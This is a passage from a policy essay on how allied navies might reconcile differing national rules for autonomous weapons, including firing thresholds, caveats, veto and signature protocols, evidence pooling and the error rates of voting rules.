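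Schmitt and Thurnher expect that as weapons get faster, more decisions will be too fast for humans to make, and they note that an opponent may also cut the link between an uncrewed system and its operator. Holding fire in those conditions can leave a crew undefended. In 1987, missiles hit the USS Stark before it had fired in its own defence.

Mass attacks also make a low error rate less reassuring. Suppose a system wrongly holds fire on 5 percent of real missiles, and its errors are independent. Against 20 missiles, the chance of at least one such error is about 64 percent. To keep that chance at 5 percent, the system could wrongly hold fire on only about one missile in 390. To achieve this with the same sensors, its operators would have to lower the threshold for firing and accept more false engagements.

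Self-defence explains why M is high, but it is not evidence of what the object is. A captain has the right to stop an attacker but can mistake something else for one, as when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. In both incidents, the crews believed they understood the situation well enough to act as they did, so they could not have worked out from the stakes alone which mistake they were making.

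### Why defensive weapons have more freedom

Existing policy already allows fast defence. Schmitt and Thurnher recount that by 2013 American forces had for many years operated Aegis at sea and Patriot on land, both of which could engage incoming missiles while a person supervised. The Pentagon then had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons except supervised ones for the local defence of crewed vehicles and installations. Directive 3000.09 likewise exempts supervised weapons from its special senior review if they defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks and target objects rather than people.

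The location of these weapons makes their behaviour easier to predict. A ship's gun defends a small area around the ship, and the crew can watch that area and switch the gun off. The Phalanx gun selects incoming missiles by characteristics such as speed and altitude, which few civilian objects share. Wood goes further, writing that anti-missile systems face targets that can "only be hostile". This is true of an incoming enemy missile, but the system has to determine from a radar track whether the target is one.

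An attacker usually has more choice than a missile defender. Commanders planning a strike on a suspected ammunition truck can often wait for another look or attack it later, so missing one opportunity does less harm. A munition searching a wide area may also encounter civilian vehicles much more often than a warship's defensive gun encounters civilian objects flying at missile speed. The permissive rule for missile defence therefore depends on a short deadline, serious harm from waiting and a target that is relatively easy to recognise.

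A small boat may leave as little time to decide as a missile does, but it may not be as easy to recognise. A threshold of 0.10, which may suit a missile-defence gun, would let the same gun fire on a boat that has an almost 90% chance of being harmless. F also differs, because a false alarm in missile defence may hit only a decoy or empty air, while a false alarm about a boat is likely to kill the people aboard. A navy that uses one gun against both needs separate thresholds, and the gun has to identify the kind of target before it applies the lower one.

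### Opponents who learn to create doubt

Opponents can exploit a predictable rule for holding fire. The old Manual's warning about fighters who hide among civilians reflected the view of W. Hays Parks, a combat veteran and Pentagon lawyer who contributed to its drafts. Parks argued that the Protocol's presumption put the whole burden of distinguishing combatants from civilians on the attacking force.

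An autonomous system may be especially easy to study. An opponent could send harmless boats towards a warship and record what makes its weapon hold fire. If nets on deck lower the score from 0.93 to 0.70, the next attack boats will carry nets. A human crew might also be fooled, but not all crews would react the same way. If a whole fleet runs the same software, what the opponent learns from one ship will work against all of them.

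Fighters who pose as fishermen violate their duty to distinguish themselves from civilians. The real fishermen have done nothing wrong and keep their protection. If the navy responds to the disguise by lowering its threshold to 0.60, it will stop more attackers but also sink more fishing boats, which the opponent may welcome as propaganda.

Opponents can also exploit a willingness to fire. Suppose a ship with 30 interceptors faces 20 missiles and 20 decoys that it cannot tell apart. If it fires at everything in random order, it will run out with ten objects still approaching, and on average five of them will be missiles. A low threshold then fails to protect the ship, because each shot at a decoy uses an interceptor that the ship needs for a missile.

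When intent is in doubt, a better response is to prompt the other party to reveal more. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest this for cyber attacks, where a system could warn an intruder and treat continued intrusion as a sign of intent. A warship can broadcast a warning to an unidentified boat, change course to see whether it follows, or send an uncrewed craft to inspect it. But these measures take time, and a fisherman with a broken radio may ignore a warning just as an attacker would.

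A navy could also keep its thresholds secret and vary them from day to day, so opponents learn less from each test. But fishermen would then find it harder to learn how close they can safely come.

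## The case for letting the most cautious ally prevail

Allies who weigh the stakes differently will have different rules for firing on the same boat. One possible coalition fallback rule is that if any ally's system would hold fire, they all do. Supporters present this as an automated version of limits that coalitions of human forces have accepted for decades, though those limits usually bind only the state that imposes them.

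### The red card

Governments that send forces to a coalition often attach national caveats, which may keep troops out of one province, forbid night patrols or rule out a certain weapon. No government can foresee every target, so in coalition air campaigns a state may also give an officer at headquarters its "red card", the power to refuse a particular strike that involves its forces or territory.

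During NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, allied governments reviewed sensitive targets in advance, and an objection from one ally could stop a strike. France objected to several targets, including bridges in Belgrade that were still standing when the war ended. But some American aircraft and cruise missiles flew under national orders, outside NATO's procedures, and an ally's objection had much less effect on those missions. The French defence ministry later complained about them.

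Caveats on ground forces are narrower still. In Afghanistan, Germany's limits kept most of its troops in the north, while American, British and Canadian troops fought in the south. If the most cautious ally had prevailed, Germany's limits would have applied to those troops too.

### Why allies have different rules

*Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*, by Goddard (2017), a barrister in the Royal Navy, examines how states can fight together while each protects its own legal position. The most visible legal differences between allies come from treaties. When Goddard wrote, the United States had not joined either of the 1977 Additional Protocols or the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Of its 27 NATO partners, 21 had joined all four.

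These gaps are smaller than they look, because every state is a party to the 1949 Geneva Conventions and much of the remaining law binds all states as customary law. But states with the same obligations may still interpret them differently or accept different levels of legal risk. Domestic law also adds limits. Japan's constitution, for example, restricts its forces more tightly than international law does.

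Allies also differ in their policies on autonomous weapons. Burak Oktenli's *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (2026) contrasts Germany with the United States. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control, while the American directive permits autonomous weapons subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment". NATO expert groups have used the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects.

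According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, 42 states endorsed meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia was not among them, and it has co-sponsored working papers on the subject with the United States and Britain. The three AUKUS partners may therefore agree more in diplomacy than in the limits they set for their own forces.

Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, warned that differing views on ethics could lead allies to field systems with different legal authorisations and rules of engagement. The study covered military AI other than autonomous weapons. A mismatch between allies' autonomous weapons would have more direct consequences.

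### What each state answers for

The law of state responsibility helps explain why governments want a veto. The standard account is a set of articles by the UN's International Law Commission, which are influential but not binding in themselves. Under these articles, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its own obligations. Allies can have different obligations, so the same strike can be lawful for one and unlawful for another.

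A state is responsible for what its armed forces do in an official capacity, even when they disobey orders. If this principle applies to machines, a navy could not deny responsibility for a shot by arguing that its software had violated the rules of engagement.

A state rarely stops being responsible for its forces when it puts them under a foreign commander. Responsibility passes to the other state only if that state has exclusive direction and control, and governments usually keep the power to veto an action or withdraw. Goddard describes a case in which Dutch troops in Iraq served under a British headquarters. The European Court of Human Rights still attributed their conduct to the Netherlands, which had kept full command and its own rules on the use of force.

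The Supreme Court of the Netherlands took a broad view of control in two cases about Dutch peacekeepers who evicted people from their compound at Srebrenica in 1995. Some of those evicted died. The court attributed the evictions to the Dutch state, partly because the government could have prevented them if it had known in time. On that reasoning, a government that keeps a red card over its forces will also find it hard to deny that it controls them.

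A state can also be responsible for helping another state break the law. The help need not be essential, but it must contribute significantly, as a base, logistical support or shared intelligence might. Two conditions narrow this rule considerably:

- The assisting state must know the circumstances of the unlawful act. The Commission's commentary goes further and requires an intention to facilitate it, which some lawyers consider too restrictive.
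- The act must be unlawful for both states.

Suppose ship B sends its radar track to ship A, which uses it to attack what A's commander knows is a civilian ferry. The attack breaches customary law, which binds both states, so B's state may share responsibility if it knew what A was about to do. If the attack were prohibited only by a treaty that A's state had never joined, B's state would not be responsible under the general rule on assistance, although a particular treaty may forbid such help. In an engagement that lasts seconds, B's officials may also not know about the attack until it is over.

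Goddard concludes that no general principle forbids states from operating alongside partners with different legal standards. A cautious government therefore has a strong legal reason to control its own forces, but a much weaker one to control its partners'.

That distinction is easiest to apply when each ship uses its own sensors and weapons, and harder in a shared system where one state supplies the radar, another the weapon and a third the officer who configures the network. Oktenli points out that any of the three could plausibly be responsible for a strike, and that nobody designates one in advance. If a British uncrewed submarine carries an American torpedo, both governments might give instructions for the torpedo's launch. Conduct that follows two states' joint instructions may be attributable to both, so each has a reason to insist on its own limits.

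### How the 2026 protocol finds the common limit

Oktenli's most detailed answer is the Coalition Authority Interoperability Protocol, a proposal published in Geopolitical Monitor. *Who Fires The Shot?* (2026), a repost on Eurasia Review dated 13 July, carries Oktenli's name. No state appears to have adopted or tested the protocol as of early December 2026. The AUKUS force and four-nation patrol in the original article are both worked examples on paper, although it describes the approach as "demonstrated" on them.

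Existing technical standards let one country's control station operate another's drone, but they do not record whose limits apply when the drone is about to fire. This used to be unnecessary because a human operator fired the weapon under the authority of a national chain of command. The protocol would put that authority into a form that machines can read and enforce.

Each state first writes a national authority profile, which lists the levels of autonomy it recognises, what each level permits, the thresholds between them and the legal basis for each level. One level might allow only defensive interception, a second might add autonomous engagements under human supervision, and a third might let the system start engagements itself within agreed rules. States register these profiles with the coalition before they deploy.

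Software then compares the profiles in pairs to find equivalent levels. An American level that lets a human supervisor veto an engagement might match a partner's level that requires a human override. A more permissive American level might have no equivalent in that partner's profile, in which case the coalition cannot use it in any operation the partner joins.

The software uses these comparisons to compute the "coalition floor", the highest level that every member accepts. Despite its name, the floor is an upper limit on what the coalition may use. If one state accepts all three levels, another accepts the first two and a third accepts only the first, the coalition may use only the first.

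A "dependency cap" keeps that limit up to date during the operation. The software recalculates it when a state joins, leaves or changes its profile, or when the mission changes, for example from a peacetime patrol to open hostilities. Different parts of a force can have different caps, so a strict limit on missile defence need not apply to supply vehicles. A system that two allies build together follows the stricter of their rules at each relevant level.

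Geopolitical Monitor presents the cap as a computable form of NATO's national caveats, under which the rules for an operation reflect what all the members accept. The Afghan example fits that description poorly, because Germany's caveats left the American rules unchanged. The comparison works better for a single system that several states own or operate, because the same weapon cannot stay in the north under one owner's caveat while fighting in the south under another owner's rules.

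In the article's AUKUS example, the United States is the most permissive partner, Australia is in between, and Britain is the most restrictive, requiring a human in or on the loop for lethal decisions. The protocol's cap, which is meant to enforce caution, would follow the most restrictive partner on lethal autonomy but leave more freedom for defence by letting systems intercept an incoming missile or torpedo automatically.

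### Signatures for different kinds of action

A permitted type of action still needs authorisation in each case. Every state keeps its own cryptographic keys in protected hardware, and a coalition strike order becomes valid only when enough states have signed it. Members negotiate the required number for each type of action before deployment. The article suggests defaults and applies some to a patrol by American, Japanese, Indian and Australian forces.

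| Type of action | Suggested signatures | Four-nation patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against a confirmed incoming threat | One | One |
| Attack on a type of target that the allies vetted beforehand | A majority | Two of four |
| Attack on any other type of target | All | Not specified |

Only the last type gives every member a veto over an individual attack. If two of four signatures were enough, the United States and Australia could authorise a strike on a vetted type of target while Japan and India both declined to sign. The cap would still protect Japan and India from kinds of action that their profiles forbid, but they could not stop a permitted kind of attack on the grounds that they doubted a particular boat was hostile.

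The protocol therefore favours the most cautious ally when members set general limits, but often lets less cautious allies decide about a particular target. For defence, even one willing state is enough, because a ship under missile attack can't wait for three other governments.

The article does not specify whether an officer or a program decides when a state's hardware signs. If an officer has to approve each order, the coalition can act no faster than its officers. If programs decide, errors with a single shared cause could produce all four signatures. The cryptography can show that a state's key signed the order, but not that the state had independent evidence.

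The protocol also includes a way to trace responsibility without exposing secrets. Each state keeps its own classified log. Whenever a handover, authorisation or engagement order crosses national lines, it gives its partners a hash, a short code calculated from the log entry. If anyone later alters the entry, the code no longer matches. An agreed verification body could confirm which state authorised each step without reading the classified material. The hash proves that an entry existed and has not changed, but it cannot show that the entry was accurate.

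### What happens when allies lose contact

The failure rule is stricter than the signature rules. Any change that narrows the coalition's authority takes effect at once, but widening it requires evidence of recovery and fresh authorisation, however much time has passed.

Geopolitical Monitor describes three failures that trigger this rule. A state's profile may be too ambiguous for the software to match with the others. Signatures on one action may conflict, which could mean a communications fault, unsynchronised clocks or tampering. Or the network may split into groups of ships that can't reach each other. The protocol treats a split as normal at sea, where distance, weather and jamming often interrupt links.

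The four-nation patrol shows why the rule matters. If the network splits into two pairs of allies, each pair has the two signatures it needs to attack a vetted type of target. One pair could authorise an attack on the boat while the other, with a different view of it, decided to leave it alone. Under the failure rule, authority for a shared action shrinks as soon as the allies cannot reach a member whose confirmation the action needs, so the two pairs cannot carry on as separate coalitions under the old permissions.

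The cap also does not rise automatically when the strictest member loses contact, because any increase requires fresh authorisation. Suppose India has the lowest limit and its ship drops off the network. If the software recalculated the cap for the remaining three states, an opponent could loosen the coalition's rules by jamming one ship.

After the link returns, members must confirm who is still taking part and authorise the mission again. If separated groups made different decisions, the protocol reconciles them towards the more conservative one. This can cancel an attack that has not begun, but it cannot reverse one already carried out.

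Under the protocol, a system that cannot reach its partners falls back to the most conservative limit in the standing authorisation its coalition agreed to beforehand. If that limit allows defensive interception, the system does not have to hold fire and may shoot down a missile without further approval.

### How AULA handles several states' caveats

In AULA, the legal-checkpoint architecture of Blycha and colleagues, each state in a coalition registers its systems at home, and a contract between two states' systems records both states' caveats. The checkpoints on both sides then run the same version of the terms before either system acts. If a system breaches a caveat, the log records the breach against the responsible state.

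AULA does not calculate a common limit, so the result depends on the wording of each caveat. If C's state writes that its own systems may not fire without human approval, ship A remains free to fire. If it writes that nobody may use C's radar track for an attack without human approval, A must find another source or wait for an officer to approve. A third wording could stop A from firing at all while C waits. Two allies could use AULA to write either a strict coalition rule or a conventional caveat that binds only the state that wrote it.

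Caveats can prevent a shot only if both sides have compatible software. If one side cannot run the agreed terms, the written contract still governs, but the systems compare their records only after the act, so the caveat only helps to establish who broke the agreement.

For joint approval, AULA splits a credential into shares. Each named party's checkpoint releases its share only after independently approving the act, and the act goes ahead once enough shares are combined. The parties choose how many shares are required, up to all of them. This resembles the protocol's signatures, except that AULA has no default required number for defence or for vetted targets.

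To use this method between navies, and not just between a commander and a legal officer, allies would have to agree on who may approve and what happens if one approver cannot be reached. Blycha and colleagues leave detailed discussion of lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

### The three ships again

In the three-ship example, only B's estimate of 0.70 falls short of the shared threshold, but C still needs human approval to fire. In the article on NATO, Oktenli recommends that a shared system default to the strictest threshold that any participating state has declared. C's requirement would then apply to A as well, so A could not fire without human approval.

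That recommendation deals with C's rule but not with B's estimate. A and B have the same threshold of 0.90, so choosing the stricter threshold has no effect on either. To make B's doubt count, the allies must extend the rule from orders to evidence, so that one estimate below the threshold stops everyone. All three ships then hold for two separate reasons, C's rule and B's estimate.

The ships hold fire until both reasons for restraint are removed. If C's officer approves, the ships still hold because B's estimate is only 0.70. If B gets a better view and raises its estimate to 0.92, they still need the officer's approval. The allies must also decide whether C's officer can approve a shot by A, or whether A needs approval from its own chain of command.

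The protocol can produce a different result depending on how the allies classify the shot. The table assumes that their profiles allow automatic defence and that two of the three states must sign for a vetted type of target.

| Classification of the shot | Signatures needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against a confirmed incoming threat | One | A may fire on its own signature |
| Attack on a vetted type of target | Two of three | A may fire after human approval if C signs, although B objects |
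| Attack on any other type of target | Three | All hold, because B does not sign |

The classification can therefore matter more than the allies' estimates. A's captain sees a boat racing towards a warship as an incoming threat, but B's estimate of 0.70 gives B a reason to deny that anyone has confirmed the threat. The article does not specify who decides what counts as confirmed. If each state may decide for itself, a permissive ally can avoid B's veto by describing its shot as defence. Limiting the one-signature rule to missiles and torpedoes would close that gap and leave fast boats under the stricter rules.

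### Reasons to accept the strictest answer

Supporters of the rule argue first that no state should be party to an act it forbids. When A and B operate separate ships, B can avoid legal responsibility for most of A's shots by not taking part, but it cannot so easily avoid the consequences. If A sinks a fishing boat, the boat's government may blame the whole formation and retaliate against whichever ship it can reach.

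Oktenli's earlier article in Global Security Review describes this danger as entrapment at machine speed. In December 2024 the United States and Japan issued guidelines on extended deterrence, America's promise to defend its ally. The guidelines reinforced their procedures for consulting each other about the gravest decisions, but ministers cannot consult during an engagement that lasts a few seconds. An ally's machine could therefore start an escalation that Washington then has to deal with. This risk supports a veto over partners' weapons better than the law of state responsibility does, because retaliation does not depend on a court's view of who was responsible.

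But B's veto could also stop A from shooting a real attacker, and A's crew might then die because of a decision their government did not make. Supporters can exempt urgent self-defence, as the protocol does, but each exemption gives B less protection.

A second argument is that allies can correct a decision to wait as long as they still have time to act. If the ships wait for 60 of the officer's 100 seconds in the earlier example, the boat will be 1,800 metres away and 40 seconds will remain. Meanwhile, B can send A the image that lowered B's estimate, or A can point out something B's sensors missed.

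Waiting is especially useful when allies disagree about the facts, because the disagreement suggests that at least one of them has relevant information another lacks. When they disagree only about the rules, waiting helps mainly by giving C's officer time to reply.

The third argument is that a rule agreed beforehand lets everyone plan. A commander who knows that C's presence will require human approval for every attack can keep an officer available, or place C's ship where fast decisions are less likely to be needed. Governments can decide whether to join on those terms, and lawyers can examine the rule before anyone has to use it. Oktenli also wants allies to rehearse disagreements about thresholds in exercises and to log which threshold a system applied.

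A known rule helps only if its categories are clear. Commanders who have memorised the number of signatures required for each type of action may still argue about whether an approaching boat is a "confirmed" threat. Exercises could expose such disputes before an operation, particularly if planners include cases in which the sensors conflict and one ally's officer does not answer. *Global Security Review* also proposes a common procedure for halting any coalition member's system, so that an ally who notices a mistake would know how to stop the system.

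Cautious states may also join operations they would otherwise avoid, because the rule lets each state keep its own limits. Oktenli argues that asking Japan to relax its constitutional limits, or asking India to relax its reading of human control, would fail in domestic politics. Without an agreed limit, a four-nation patrol could either approve everything manually or improvise and face the legal dispute afterwards.

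That benefit depends on what the more permissive allies gain. If Japan's ships and sensors make the patrol much stronger, the United States may accept stricter limits on its own systems while Japan takes part. If Japan contributes only one small vessel, the United States may prefer to leave Japan out or to operate separately, as it did with some of its aircraft over Yugoslavia.

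## The case against a coalition restraint rule, and the alternatives

Critics of a restraint rule warn that a powerful ally may operate on its own. They also argue that the rule gives control to the least willing member, leaves partners exposed when someone attacks them, and gives opponents an easy way to make a whole fleet hold fire.

### The least willing member decides for everyone

When the strictest limit binds the whole force, a new member can tighten that limit but never loosen it. A state that sends one patrol boat has the same veto as a state that sends an aircraft carrier.

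If one country's caveat bound every ally, even a small party in that country's government could restrict everyone else's ships. In *Comparing Caveats*, Saideman and Auerswald drew on about 85 interviews with senior officials and officers to explain why countries restricted their troops in Afghanistan. They concluded that coalition governments tend to attach more caveats than governments in which one president or prime minister decides, because reluctant parties demand conditions before they agree to send troops.

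NATO commanders in Afghanistan worked under 50 to 80 known restrictions, or caveats, plus an unknown number that allies had not declared. General John Craddock, then NATO's top military commander, said caveats increased the risk to every service member there. Saideman and Auerswald add that caveats and troop shortages together eased pressure on insurgents and forced the United States to nearly double its troop numbers in 2009.

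A count of restrictions doesn't show how many of them changed an operation, and the shortage of troops would have helped the insurgents anyway. The best-known caveats also concerned where soldiers could go, not how sure they had to be before firing. According to a more favourable assessment from Harvard's Belfer Center, NATO's contribution in Afghanistan was significant and positive, though perhaps not enough for victory, and the mission promoted political cohesion among the allies.

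Supporters of the restraint rule can reply that planners choose who takes part in each task. A navy with strict limits could clear mines or escort supply ships, where its veto would rarely matter. Assigning tasks this way works in a large fleet with time to plan, but not when a group of three ships encounters a fast boat.

### A partner under attack

In the spring of 2006 a riot broke out in Meymana, in north-western Afghanistan, and attackers outgunned the Norwegian team based there. *NATO at War* (2014), a book chapter by Auerswald and Saideman, recounts that headquarters could not send the nearest allied forces because of their caveats. Germany, the most important contributor in the area, did not let its troops leave their own sector. British troops moving into the far south eventually sent a relief force, in what a senior American general called "a near thing".

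The caveats that hurt the Norwegians bound only the states that imposed them. Bosnia offers a closer parallel to a mutual veto. Under the "dual-key" arrangement that NATO (1994) describes, UN and NATO commanders decided jointly on the targets and execution of air strikes, so either side could block a strike. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, which the UN had declared a safe area. According to a United States Holocaust Memorial Museum report on a conference about the town's fall (USHMM 2015), the participants agreed that the dual key had hampered an effective response. Speakers also blamed poor coordination between politicians and commanders, and the failure to threaten air power systematically before August 1995.

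The best reply is to exempt defence from the restraint rule. A coalition rule that let any member defend a partner would have served the Norwegians better than the separate national caveats did. But an exemption would permit allies to fire without obliging them to. Even NATO's mutual defence clause leaves each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary".

### Opponents who look for hesitation

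In Global Security Review, Burak Oktenli warns that an opponent can adjust a provocation until one ally's systems respond and another's hold back, and can learn both states' rules from the pattern. Oktenli points to China's maritime militia and aggressive aircraft interceptions, which stay below the level of armed attack, and to similar Russian pressure on NATO members.

This argument is against visible differences between allies, and a common restraint rule would hide some of them. If all three ships hold whenever one does, an observer cannot easily tell which one prompted the hold. Oktenli also counts "the credibility of restraint" as part of what makes an alliance's promises believable.

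Another weakness of the restraint rule is that an opponent needs to confuse only one member. If nets on deck fool B's classifier, the better views from A and C make no difference. If the coalition treats a lost link as a refusal, jamming B has the same effect.

Supporters can answer that an opponent gains little by making a fleet hold fire unless it then attacks, and the defensive exemption would then apply. When militia boats crowd a warship without attacking, its captain usually wants to hold fire anyway. This answer is much less convincing if the opponent's first shot could sink a ship.

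Deception can also cause the opposite mistake. In the spring of 2026, NATO fighters shot down two drones over the Baltic states, and both were Ukrainian, according to European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026). Most of the drones that had recently strayed into allied airspace were Ukrainian, and Russian electronic warfare had sent them off course. The pilots may still have been right to fire, because a stray drone can kill people where it lands. But jamming had made a friendly country's drones look like threats, and a coalition that fires more readily is more likely to shoot down friendly drones in that situation.

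### Leaving, or bringing less

A government can withhold its weapons without leaving a coalition. In 1999 the United States sent Apache attack helicopters to Albania for the Kosovo campaign but never allowed them to fight. It held them back because it was reluctant to start a ground war, not because an ally vetoed their use. Still, a navy that disliked a common restraint rule could withhold its autonomous boats in the same way.

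An ally could also run its least restricted machines on separate missions outside the coalition. Saideman and Auerswald suggest that some leaders may have relied on special forces in Afghanistan to escape the political restrictions on ordinary units. If allies did this with their machines, their partners would know less about what those machines were doing, and the rule would have reduced oversight of the systems that most need it.

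Supporters can reply that without the rule, the cautious states may stay away instead. A unified command would not remove national vetoes either. In June 1999 the American general Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, ordered British troops to block the runways at Pristina airport, where a Russian unit had arrived first. The British general Mike Jackson refused, telling Clark, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you." Clark accepted that Jackson was still under British authority. Governments will keep a veto over their own forces whatever the coalition agrees, so the dispute is over whether that veto should extend to their partners' forces.

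### Four other ways to decide

The alternatives give different results for the fast boat. A, B and C estimate the probability that it is hostile at 0.93, 0.70 and 0.95, respectively. All three require at least 0.90, and C also requires human approval.

| Rule | Result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Each system follows its own state's rules | A fires, B holds, C waits | An answer from C's officer would let C fire too |
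| A lead nation or joint commander decides | Fire under A's rules, hold under B's, wait under C's | The choice of leader |
| A majority decides | No engagement, with one vote of three to fire | An answer from C's officer |
| Members pool evidence, then vote if doubt remains | No engagement if they average their estimates | New evidence, or another way of combining it |

National rules are the simplest option. They need no link between the ships, and each government answers for its own orders. But A fires without finding out why B doubted, and B and C share the danger of retaliation. The opponent also sees the kind of split response that Oktenli describes.

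The problem can arise within a single armed force. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two loitering munitions from different manufacturers approach the same vehicle. One identifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence, while jamming prevents them from contacting a human operator. CNAS considers relying on the surveillance drone that first spotted the vehicle, calling off the strike, or letting each munition follow its own logic. It does not choose an option, but recommends standards for how autonomous systems should interact, similar to the procedures that human operators learn.

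**A lead nation or joint commander** can settle such a dispute quickly, and NATO has recently moved in this direction. At their July 2026 summit in Ankara, the allies agreed to turn the Baltic air policing mission, which allied fighters have flown since 2004, into an air defence mission. Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* explains that authority to fire moves from national capitals to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who delegates it through an operations centre to the pilot. Political leaders no longer need to consult each other before a pilot shoots down an intruding drone.

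Before the summit, according to DroneXL (2026), member states dictated how and where NATO could use their weapons. Some allies complained that the resulting patchwork of rules slowed the commander's response to air threats, European Pravda's *ЗМІ* (2026) reported, citing Politico. By September, work to put a new air defence plan into practice was under way, according to Altman's *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* (2026).

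The change shows that an alliance with long experience of caveats now thinks they cause too much delay in this task, but it is not evidence that central authority reduces mistakes. The mission uses crewed aircraft, and governments may still attach caveats to their own jets. Großwald also points out that responsibility for a misidentification now passes to NATO's military command.

In the three-ship case, a joint commander could order A to fire without waiting for C's officer, because C's caveat binds only C's ship. The commander would still have to decide whether to believe A or B, with no new information about the boat.

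Under **a majority rule**, the coalition would not fire on the boat, because only A can vote to fire. If C's officer approves in time, A and C would outvote B two to one.

The choice of question can reverse the result. A and C agree that the boat meets the 0.90 threshold, and A and B agree that a system above the threshold needs no human approval. If the allies vote on these two points separately, both pass and the shot is cleared. If they vote directly on whether to fire, a majority says no. They therefore need to agree beforehand which question to vote on, or whoever frames it may determine the outcome.

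**Pooling evidence** deals directly with the disagreement between A and B. The crudest method is to average the estimates, which gives 0.86, so the ships hold. But averaging can hide a conflict. If one of the CNAS munitions put the chance of an enemy tank at 0.95 and the other at 0.05, the average would be 0.50, which is far from both estimates.

Multiplying the three systems' odds gives a very different answer. This method is correct if each system began with even odds that the boat was hostile and then gathered independent evidence. The odds are about 13.3, 2.3 and 19 to 1, and their product is about 589 to 1, or a probability of 0.998. Even B's 0.70 strengthens the case for firing under this method, because it is above one half. But if A and C use the same radar feed, multiplying counts its evidence twice. The choice of method can therefore decide whether the ships fire, and the right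 choice depends on how much of the systems' evidence overlaps.

Sharing observations is better than sharing scores. B might send an image of nets on the boat's deck, which would lower the other estimates, or find that salt on its camera had blurred the view. If the allies share all their evidence and interpret it the same way, they should arrive at the same probability.

They may still disagree about what to do. If the pooled estimate is 0.94, B no longer has a reason to hold, but C still needs its officer's approval, because its government requires that whatever the estimate. An ally with a threshold of 0.95 would also hold. A vote can decide whether the willing ships proceed, but it can't give C's system authority that C's government has withheld.

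Pooling data also takes time and a working link, so the allies need another rule for when they lack either. And if an opponent spoofs one ship's sensor, the shared data can spread the false signal to all three and lead them to make the same mistake.

### An exception for defence

A compromise is to require restraint for attacks but let any one ally fire in defence. This answers the objection about undefended partners and keeps the strict rule for cases where waiting is usually safer. But it is hard to decide which shots are defensive.

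The UN tried to make a similar distinction in Bosnia. Its *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999) separates close air support, which protected peacekeepers under immediate attack, from air strikes, which could hit distant targets for wider military or political purposes. At Srebrenica, the distinction caused confusion over when air power could be used to protect the Dutch troops.

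NATO faces the same problem. An article on air command from JAPCC's *Sense, Make Sense, Act* describes air policing as law enforcement and air defence as warfighting, but says the boundary between peace and crisis has blurred. On 1 December 2026, Anadolu Agency's *NATO* reported that the allies had no consensus on a Polish request to shoot down Russian drones over Ukraine. Poland wants to stop the drones before they can attack allied countries, but another government could see firing into Ukrainian airspace as joining the war.

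For the fast boat, the allies could replace the word "defence" with a distance, which all of them can measure. At the boat's speed of 20 metres per second, the ship must start firing by the time the boat is 1,000 metres away. The coalition could apply the restraint rule beyond that distance and let the threatened ship apply its own rules inside it. If the boat first appears at 3,000 metres, the allies have 100 seconds to compare evidence and contact C's officer.

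A fixed distance has drawbacks. A boat with rockets could attack from farther away, and an opponent who learned the distance could loiter just outside it. Fishermen might cross the line by accident, so A would still need its 0.90 threshold.

The exception is hardest to apply when the allies disagree about a threat to one of them. Suppose the boat is heading for B. If one ally's consent is enough for defence, A may sink the boat to protect B even though B's system would hold fire. B's crew would suffer most from a missed threat, which is a good reason to let B decide. But B's estimate may be low only because its camera is faulty, and an explosion could also hit A. One solution is to let B's officer, but not its classifier, refuse protection when only B is in danger.

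### Publishing the rules and stopping each other's machines

Oktenli's national authority profiles and common halt procedure would work with any of these decision rules. Allies would publish the profiles, which would also list the conditions that require human review and the ways to recall a pending action.

Profiles could prevent some of the surprises NATO had with human forces. Saideman and Auerswald describe unwritten caveats that allies discovered only during a crisis, and "soft caveats" that units imposed on themselves to avoid political trouble at home. For an autonomous system to follow a limit, a government has to write that limit into the system, which makes limits harder to hide. But C's officer could still have private instructions to refuse.

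Publishing the profiles conflicts with secrecy, and with Oktenli's own warning that opponents will study differences between allies. Many governments classify their rules of engagement, and Estonia's defence minister declined to describe the new powers of pilots in the Baltic mission. Governments could partly solve this by publishing the broad levels of authority and sharing exact thresholds only with partners. They could use the coalition registry proposed in Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer*, although the risk of a leak grows with the number of partners. The profiles would also need common definitions of words such as "hostile" and "confirmed". The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* recommends a technical glossary for military AI because allies interpret the same terms according to different treaties, rules and cultural norms.

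The effect of a common halt procedure depends on who may use it. If B can halt A's system whenever it has doubts, B regains the veto it lacks under the other rules. If only A's officers can halt A's system, B can only request a halt, though a shared procedure would make the request faster and clearer. An opponent who obtained the halt signal could disarm the whole formation, so the system must verify the sender.

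A halted system also needs a rule for restarting, as the Modern War Institute at West Point points out. One workable rule would let any partner pause an attack for 20 seconds, once per target, after which the owner's officer would decide whether to resume. If the boat were 3,000 metres away, it would come 400 metres closer during the pause. Within 1,000 metres, the threatened ship would have no time to spare, so partners could no longer pause the attack.

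## How voting rules change a coalition's errors

Each way of settling a disagreement has its own error rates, which show up only over many encounters. Suppose the three ships meet thousands of boats, and each ship's system recognises 90% of hostile boats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Suppose too that the systems' errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely.

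### Three independent systems

If all three systems must flag a boat before anyone fires, the probabilities multiply. The coalition catches 72.9% of hostile boats (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and wrongly engages 0.0125% of harmless ones (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05).

If two flags are enough, the coalition also fires when exactly two systems flag the boat. Any of the three systems can be the one that doesn't flag it, so this adds 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243 to the probability of firing on a hostile boat, for a total of 97.2%. For a harmless boat, it adds 3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.007125, for a total of 0.725%.

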